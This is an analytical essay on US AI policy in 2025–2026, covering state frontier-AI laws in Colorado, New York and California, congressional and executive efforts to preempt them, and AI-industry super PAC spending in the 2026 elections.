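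The repeal moved policy in the direction expected under corrosive capture, but the evidence that xAI or other AI developers caused it is weak. Earlier drafts of the revision would help settle the question. If legislators still planned to keep the impact assessments as late as April 2026, the lawsuits probably mattered a great deal, but if the assessments had been cut from the drafts months earlier, the lawsuits probably affected little more than the timing.

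Musk endorsed SB 1047, but his company later sued over a different state law. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want rules against catastrophes and object to rules about discrimination. Calling a company "for" or "against" regulation therefore means little unless you name the rule.

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. The attorney general still had to write the detailed rules and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October 2026. Enforcement was still suspended that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

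### New York borrows California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which resembled SB 1047, in June 2025. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It banned developers from releasing these models if they were unsafe. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores. When Bores later ran for Congress, AI-industry donors paid to oppose his campaign.

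In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with wording nearly identical to that of SB 53. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Legislators negotiated some stricter terms before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She signed the promised amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

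City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargaining. Hochul's proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident, and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. Legislators got the deadline back to 72 hours, and companies must also report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred. Legislators also got a new state office to oversee AI developers, and a requirement that safety plans explain in detail how a company will "handle" risks, whereas SB 53 requires plans to explain only how it "approaches" them. But they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a duty to report imminent threats. The maximum fine is now $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

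They also lost the test based on computing costs, which Hochul replaced with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The legislature's version would have applied in full to a start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, spent $500 million on computing power to train a model and had revenue of $50 million. Under the amended law, that start-up avoids the heaviest duties, even if its model is as capable as OpenAI's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gain nothing from this change because their revenue is far above the threshold. The change lowers the barrier to entry for well-funded start-ups, which also helps the venture capital firms behind them.

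Hochul justified the amendments partly by writing in a memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague drafting would justify a clearer definition of an unsafe model, but it does not explain why the amendments removed the ban on releasing one. The wish to match California explains more, because companies save money when two states require the same documents. But Hochul accepted a different deadline and oversight office, so she cannot have considered a perfect match essential.

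Two other explanations are possible. Hochul faced re-election in 2026 and may not have wanted a fight with wealthy donors, though a strict AI law could also have won her votes. She may also have thought that a law close to California's would be easier to defend against the federal government. However, she did sign despite federal threats, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

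OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's final law, according to The Machine Herald (2026). An OpenAI executive welcomed its closer match with California's. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. Matching state laws are less of a patchwork, but these two also lack SB 1047's audit requirement and release ban. OpenAI therefore probably objected in 2024 to the bill's requirements as much as to state regulation itself.

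The order of events in New York fits regulatory capture better than the order in Colorado does. Legislators passed a strict bill, companies lobbied the governor, and the governor proposed a weaker one. But the wording came from California's SB 53 rather than from a company's letter. Companies and legislators had already fought over that wording in Sacramento, so a concession the industry won there could reach New York without the industry having to win it again. Gounardes complained that technology and venture capital firms were trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us". Bores thought the final deal had at least proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

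## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

Congress could override the AI laws of California, New York and every other state with one bill, which is called preemption. Technology companies and the Trump administration pressed Congress to do this in 2025, but it refused twice. President Trump then issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold money from states that had them. The order put pressure on a few states, but a president cannot repeal a state's laws. The leading bill in Congress is now much narrower than what the industry first wanted, and in November 2026 one of its two main sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

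### The case for one national rulebook

The best argument for a single federal law is that a developer sells the same model in all fifty states. An employer can follow Colorado's rules on hiring software in Colorado and Utah's in Utah, but nobody can afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. The strictest state may therefore set the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. If California had enacted SB 1047, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could in practice have kept a model from customers in Ohio.

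The Trump administration made this argument in the legislative framework it published on 20 March 2026. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Some supporters of stricter rules agree. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in an op-ed that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines", as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports.

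Companies also complain about the cost of following many different laws. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

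Supporters of preemption also worry that Chinese companies will catch up while American developers deal with fifty sets of rules. How serious this is depends on what the rules require. When Trahan's office gave examples of the frontier safety laws that a federal bill should replace, it named three, from California, New York and Illinois. If each cost a developer $5 million a year, the total over three years would be $45 million, or 0.45% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on AI in that time. That is unlikely to decide a race with China. A state that banned the release of a model could cause a much longer delay. The argument is therefore stronger against laws that states might pass than against the ones they have already passed.

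### What would replace the state laws

Cancelling state AI laws without a federal law to replace them could leave no rules in place. EFF, a digital rights group, raised this objection in 2025 to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House voted for two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. EFF argued that Congress responds to new technology far more slowly than the states do, and that the ban would cancel existing protections and stop states from reacting to new harms.

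States can also learn from one another's laws. New York copied most of California's text and then changed the parts its legislators disliked, so counting state bills overstates how much these two laws differ. The leading federal bill also uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its central requirement, a published safety plan. Congress would have had fewer examples to work from if it had frozen state law in 2025.

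A federal law at least as strict as the state laws would answer much of this objection, so the dispute is mainly about preempting state laws while setting weak federal rules or none.

### Why a company might prefer a single venue

A company that dislikes a rule has to defeat it in every state that matters, while the rule's supporters need to win only once if a large state sets the standard for the country. Suppose ten such states each consider the rule, and it has a 10% chance of passing in each. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one of them passes it is:

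1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If only Congress can legislate, and the rule has the same 10% chance there, the company's risk falls from 65% to 10%. States copy one another, so the real difference is probably smaller. But Congress has more stages at which opponents can stop a bill, so the federal figure may be below 10%.

Lobbying only in Washington also costs less than lobbying state by state. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. He signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports. A company or trade association needs far more staff to do this in dozens of state capitals than in Washington alone.

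A company that seeks a single national law risks losing everywhere if it loses in Congress. If it expected Congress to write strict rules, it might prefer to leave regulation to the states. Wanting a national law is therefore not evidence that a company wants weak rules. A better test is whether it accepts federal rules as strict as the state rules they would replace. Anthropic said in 2025 that it preferred a federal standard to state laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in *The New York Times* because it came with no federal rules. NetChoice, a trade association that had supported the ban, later objected to the audits in a bill that would have combined preemption with federal safety rules.

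### Two defeats in 2025

A ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI first appeared in section 43201(c) of the House version of Trump's 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made it a condition for states to receive broadband money, partly because the Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions concern spending or taxes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years, but then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

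Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged senators to support the ban, the *Financial Times* reported that June. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, along with child-safety and digital-rights groups. The 99 votes to remove the ban overstate the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear that the ban would fail, and the House had already passed it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise authority over AI remains.

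Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. A coalition of technology companies wanted the bill to preempt state AI laws, and David Sacks backed them from the White House. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) reports that other Republicans had opposed including it, even though Trump supported the measure.

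Both attempts put the clause in a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass. This is a sensible tactic, because a separate bill could have died in committee or for lack of 60 votes in the Senate. The tactic also gives legislators less time to examine the clause. But opponents noticed the clause both times, and Congress could easily drop it without endangering the rest of the bill.

### The executive order

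Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's remark. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to fight state AI laws in court. It also barred any state whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" from receiving non-deployment funds from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband in places that lack it. States can spend these funds on purposes other than building networks.

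The order does not cancel any state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The funding condition may also be vulnerable in court, because it resembles the one the Senate removed from the budget bill five months earlier.

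Federal threats can still change state policy, even if the federal government might lose in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law after xAI and the Justice Department challenged it, though its governor had wanted changes for two years. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's Republicans had a political reason to avoid a dispute with a Republican president. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida.

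The pressure was less effective in other states. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, Connecticut enacted SB 5, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill, in May 2026. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on AI did not end his political career, even in a Republican state.

### The March framework and the FTC's statement

In the March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when other people break the law with their models, but they could still enforce general child-protection laws. The framework does not bind Congress, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, but it indicates what the president is likely to sign. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection". Blackburn,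 who had helped to defeat the moratorium, was now willing to consider a national law that included protections she cared about. She released her own proposal, which covered children's safety, consumer protection, platforms' liability and intellectual property.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then suggested that existing federal law might override some state rules. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The executive order had asked the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful output. The theory is that a developer deceives its users if it changes an accurate answer to comply with a state discrimination law. Under the proposed statement, federal law would override a law like Colorado's 2024 Act wherever the two conflict.

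This theory has at least two problems. Colorado's 2024 Act required companies to take care that their systems did not discriminate, but it did not require false answers, so there may be no conflict. Courts are also less likely to defer to the FTC than they once were. When the Supreme Court sided with the banking regulator in the 1996 Citibank case, it had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a rule it abandoned in 2024. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency had no power to preempt state law. By late November no court had settled the question, and Colorado had replaced its 2024 Act before the FTC voted.

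Trump could act where Congress did not because an executive order needs only the president's signature, while a bill must first pass both chambers. The industry therefore had far fewer people to persuade at the White House, and Sacks already agreed with it. But the order is legally weaker than a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

Technology companies' documented support for preemption in the defence bill shows only that they wanted the same result as the order, not that they caused it. The timing makes it look as if the industry went to the president after failing in Congress, but Trump had publicly supported a national standard before he signed the order, and his administration opposed regulation on many other subjects. Records of companies proposing the task force or the funding condition would be much stronger evidence that they caused the order.

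### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have exchanged preemption for federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while allowing laws on how people use them. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

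Almost every organised group objected to some part of the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the protections in state law from a floor into a ceiling. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

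The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). But NetChoice, one of the industry's main lobby groups, had serious complaints about it, including that the audits could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

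The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not be a basis for "productive dialogue" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors.

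Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- publishing information about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- having outsiders audit or verify that work;
- reporting safety and security incidents to a government.

States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The table shows how the main proposals would have treated four kinds of state law.

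| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans for frontier models (SB 53) | Blocked for ten years | Federal rules for three years | Federal rules with no end date |
| Summaries of training data (California's AB 2013) | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years | Probably allowed |
| Rules for employers that use hiring software | Mostly blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
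| Chatbot rules that protect children | Mostly blocked | Allowed if they concern use | Expressly allowed |

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's, but it is permanent unless Congress changes it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill's wording is less clear, and a lawyer could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not "new", because they took effect before the federal law.

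The replacement rules would be stricter than SB 53 in several ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification body licensed by the government as independent of the industry. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, and state attorneys general who opted in could seek them too. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

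SB 53 does not require audits or let the state suspend a model. The spending test would also cover some start-ups that are exempt from the heaviest duties in California and New York because their revenue is below $500 million. If the most capable models should be checked independently, replacing SB 53 with these rules would serve the public interest better, provided the federal government enforces them.

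The bill still has gaps. The section on state laws defines a developer as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, and its clause on incidents is not clearly limited to frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to make a smaller developer report a security failure, even though the federal reporting duty would not cover that developer. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law if training becomes more efficient.

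*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Without them, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the government. The critique also warns that the bill would displace named state laws even though its own rules "might not survive review". If a court struck down the federal audit requirement but left in place section 9, which displaces the state laws, developers would have no audit duty under federal or state law.

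Several critics of the June draft preferred the new version. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and strong audits in a statement that Capitol Releases published. The consumer group Public Knowledge also endorsed the new version. On 28 July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that supported the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

The changes look more like a response to the draft's opponents than a concession to the industry. The bill kept compulsory audits despite NetChoice's objection and gave states back much of the authority their legislators had defended. A single set of rules would be valuable to companies, but these revisions show little sign of a shift away from the public interest.

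### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On 16 September, two months after the Hugging Face hack, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders urging them to pass AI legislation before a worse incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Lieu, who had rejected the June draft, signed the letter alongside Trahan and Obernolte.

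On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws and cover states that have none, but leave more protective state laws in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, it would replace California's usual 15-day deadline, while New York would keep its 72-hour deadline.

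Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require a report within 72 hours but define an incident more narrowly than federal law does, so companies would report sooner but less often. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and it was unclear who would decide which rule was more protective in such cases. If courts decided, companies could sue over each difference.

A federal floor would also deny the companies much of what they wanted from preemption. They would take on new federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. At best for them, states would become less interested in passing their own laws once a decent national standard existed.

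Democrats won the House in the November midterms, so they will control which AI bills get a vote there from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the autumn, and if Congress does not pass it by early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want much broader regulation. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bill.

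Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. He has asked for a law that imposes minimal burdens, while Democrats are moving toward a federal minimum that states could exceed, so Congress may well pass neither. State laws would then stay in force, and the administration would keep trying to weaken them through lawsuits and funding conditions.

### Did public attention defeat the industry?

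The two defeats of 2025 seem to fit Culpepper's theory that business does worse on issues voters follow. The industry had money and the president's support, but it lost after governors, parents' groups and campaigners drew attention to clauses in long, complicated bills. It succeeded through routes that get less attention than a vote in Congress, such as a lawsuit in Colorado and a letter to Utah legislators.

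The changes to the federal bill fit the theory even better. The FRONTIER Act preempts state rules on safety documents, audits and incident reports, which few voters think about. Obernolte and Trahan left states free to act on children's safety, discrimination and consumer protection, where voters are more likely to notice a change. However, the theory also predicts weak federal rules on the technical subjects, and the bill's audit requirements are strong.

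Other explanations for the moratorium's failure work about as well. Most attempts to change federal law fail, whether or not voters are watching, and the industry was the side seeking change. Governors and state legislators were also defending their own power, and would probably have done so even on an issue voters had never heard of. The industry was not united either, since Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

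None of this shows that many voters followed preemption itself. Polls taken before each vote on which issues people cared about would help separate the effect of public attention from the effect of determined state officials. It would also help to compare the AI clauses with preemption clauses on other technologies that Congress considered without much publicity. If those clauses usually passed when state officials objected just as strongly, public attention would be the more likely reason that the AI clauses failed.

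## AI-industry election spending in 2025 and 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections. The main rivals were two networks with different views on regulation. One got nearly all its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other has close ties to Anthropic. In their biggest contest, a Manhattan primary, the candidate they fought over lost to someone with similar views on AI. In November, most of the candidates AI groups had backed in close races also lost. Those losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere, which weakens their defeats as evidence that money fails. The networks may also have wanted to scare other legislators away from regulating AI, but there is little evidence so far that they succeeded.

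### The crypto industry's example

The AI networks follow the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors fund to elect friendly members of Congress. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts crypto super PAC spending in 2024 at about $133 million across 67 seats. About $40 million of that went to the Senate race in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, lost his seat. Fairshake immediately took credit, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

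It isn't clear that the money caused Brown's defeat. He lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate.

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, one of the crypto industry's main goals. The law sets rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Fairshake's effect on who won Senate seats cannot have mattered much to the outcome, because the bill passed the Senate 68 to 30 and needed only 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Brown had won, the bill would have lost one vote at most, and he would still have lost his committee chair because Republicans would have had a majority without Ohio. Crypto groups spent about $10 million to help each of two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, but their Republican opponents would probably have voted for the bill as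 well.

If the money mattered, it probably did so by influencing members who were not in those races. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the bill, and some of them may have had the Ohio race in mind. But President Trump also wanted the law, and some Democrats thought regulated stablecoins would be safer than unregulated ones. Gallego himself voted to block an earlier version in May and supported the bill only after further negotiations. AI donors copied Fairshake's method, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much the spending or any of these other causes contributed to the vote.

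### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised funding. According to the reference article *Leading the Future*, one of its top officials, Josh Vlasto, used to advise Fairshake. The network wants Congress to set national AI rules that override state laws. Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million its main super PAC had raised by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings.

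Two former House members, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to stop state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. Both networks support some safeguards, including protection for children online, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished.

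| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($12.5 million each) | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026, not for elections), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Arm for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
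| Linked non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Each network can spend on both parties without putting its own name on the ads. A Democratic voter in New York sees an ad under the name Think Big rather than the name of a group whose donors include major supporters of President Trump. In October 2026, Leading the Future added another arm, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres.

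Anthropic's gift went to the non-profit, Public First Action, and Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's gift on elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the gift can free other donations for elections. Suppose the non-profit had planned to spend $10 million of other people's donations on public education about AI. If Anthropic now pays for that work, the group can spend the $10 million on elections. Lawyers also commonly interpret the legal limit on a 501(c)(4)'s political work to mean that less than half of its spending can go to politics. Every extra dollar it spends on education therefore lets it spend almost another dollar on politics, if it can raise that dollar elsewhere.

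Public First's spending is also harder to trace. Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and $15.4 million of it came from Public First Action, according to Transformer. Carson says that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X are among the non-profit's donors, but it does not publish a list. Think Big got almost all its money from Leading the Future, which has to name its donors. On the most expensive race of the year, then, the network that wants more transparency from AI companies was the less transparent one about its own money. (Leading the Future keeps its undisclosed donations in Build American AI, which runs campaigns about issues rather than candidates.)

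Other AI money went outside the two networks. Meta has concentrated on state politics, funding super PACs in Texas and California and joining Google in another for California legislative races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for one Meta committee and $20 million for another, but describes both as dormant and puts Meta's actual spending at $1.9 million. A company that wants to influence AI law has good reason to spend on state elections, because states copy one another's AI laws, as New York copied California's.

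Innovation Council Action, a newer group that favours deregulation, pledged to spend around $100 million. Its reported donors include Elon Musk and the Winklevoss twins, who made their money in crypto, according to The Next Web (2026). Such pledges are not always met in full. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but only half of it arrived.

### Why the ads rarely mention AI

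The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 running an ad in Texas before the Republican primary in March. The ad called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It never mentioned AI directly, and the closest reference was a line about Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

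The donors want a friendly member of Congress, and they can get one without persuading voters about AI. Ads praising light AI regulation would probably do worse than ads on other subjects, because they would bore most viewers and annoy many others. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites both results.

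There were exceptions. One early ad against Alex Bores in New York warned that state AI laws would create a "chaotic patchwork". In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future backed a losing candidate with an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

Such ads make elections a poor guide to what voters want done about AI. Gober's supporters chose a "Trump conservative", so a legislator would be wrong to read the result as support for preemption. The ads also make it harder for voters to hold a candidate to account, because few will know that an AI group helped.

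In a May 2026 complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges that Think Big and American Mission have been illegally hiding who ultimately receives the money they spend. Super PACs must name the recipients of their payments as well as their donors. One of Think Big's June filings, a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), lists Lantern Production Consultants LLC, with an address in Sparks, Nevada, as the payee for $357,785 of television and digital advertising. The filing does not show which firms made the ads or where they ran. A consultant can legally hire other firms, so the filing alone does not prove the allegation. If the complaint is right, the public can see who funded the ads but not who worked on them, so consultants could have other political clients without the public knowing.

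### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores was a natural target for Leading the Future. He co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and in October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district. The seat covers much of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress.

Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Jobs and Democracy PAC spent its first $450,000 for him in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Spending against him was still higher than spending for him in June. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that it had spent $3.9 million for Bores by 10 June, less than two weeks before the vote. It had spent $15 million by the end of the race, so almost three-quarters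 of its support came after that filing, when many voters may have already made up their minds.

Press reports gave several totals for spending on the race. Federal filings show that Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting Bores and Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing him, for a total of $23.19 million. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) also gives the $8.16 million figure.

| Source | Total | What it seems to cover |
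|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two networks |
| Transformer, from federal filings | $23.2 million | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | Think Big and several groups that support AI safety rules |
| WYSU | More than $29 million | All AI and technology groups |

The two higher figures include more groups. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen started, spent $3.3 million for Bores. Adding that to the amount in the filings gives $26.5 million, close to Rogelberg's total. Smaller groups could account for the rest.

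Sledge's lower figure is harder to explain, because it covers the same two networks and also comes from federal records. Duplicate entries may explain part of the $1.9 million gap. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists a payment of $294,142 three times on 15 June, but if two of those entries are copies, removing them would narrow the gap by only about $0.6 million. Sledge may also have missed some late reports. About $23 million is the better estimate for the two networks, unless the filings contain more duplicates.

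Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote and had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Lasher told supporters on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company on protecting jobs, children or the environment. In Congress he will probably vote on AI much as Bores would have.

Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get a friendlier member. It may still have gained something, because a member who has written an AI law knows the subject and can draft another, while Lasher may specialise in something else. Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival and did not get its candidate elected.

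It is also unclear whether the attacks made Bores lose. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him with $10 million. WYSU suggests that the ads mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate his defeat. To estimate the effect of the money, a researcher would need regular polls from before and after each burst of advertising. Even then, the effects of the two sides' ads in the last two weeks would be hard to separate.

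Brockman said he gave to Leading the Future as a private individual, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift on elections, so the press was too simple in often calling the race a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, a company benefits from election spending that suits it, wherever the money comes from.

### Safe seats and win rates

After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. In that analysis, Fairshake's side won 91% of races overall. It won all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%), where the money might have made a difference.

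A super PAC can get a high win rate without affecting a single race. Suppose it backs 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance, and that its money does nothing at all. It should still expect this many wins:

80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.5 = 88.4

It could then advertise a success rate of 88%. If it dropped the 20 close races, its rate would rise to 98%.

AI and crypto groups both spent this way. According to White's election-night guide, safe bets made up 61% of the contests in which either industry's super PACs spent money, but received 18% of the dollars. In the primaries, the two industries' spending met its goal in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but 28% of the money went to the losing side, according to White's *Election results*.

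Money spent on a safe seat may still gain the donor access. A member who will win anyway may remember who helped, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get to meet more senior people. Members in safe seats also tend to stay for decades and come to chair committees. But a win rate is not evidence of access.

### The November results

The AI groups spent much less in the general election than in the primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of direct AI spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on any such race was in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. Estimates of that spending range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and more than half of it came from Building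 the Future, the pro-data-centre arm.

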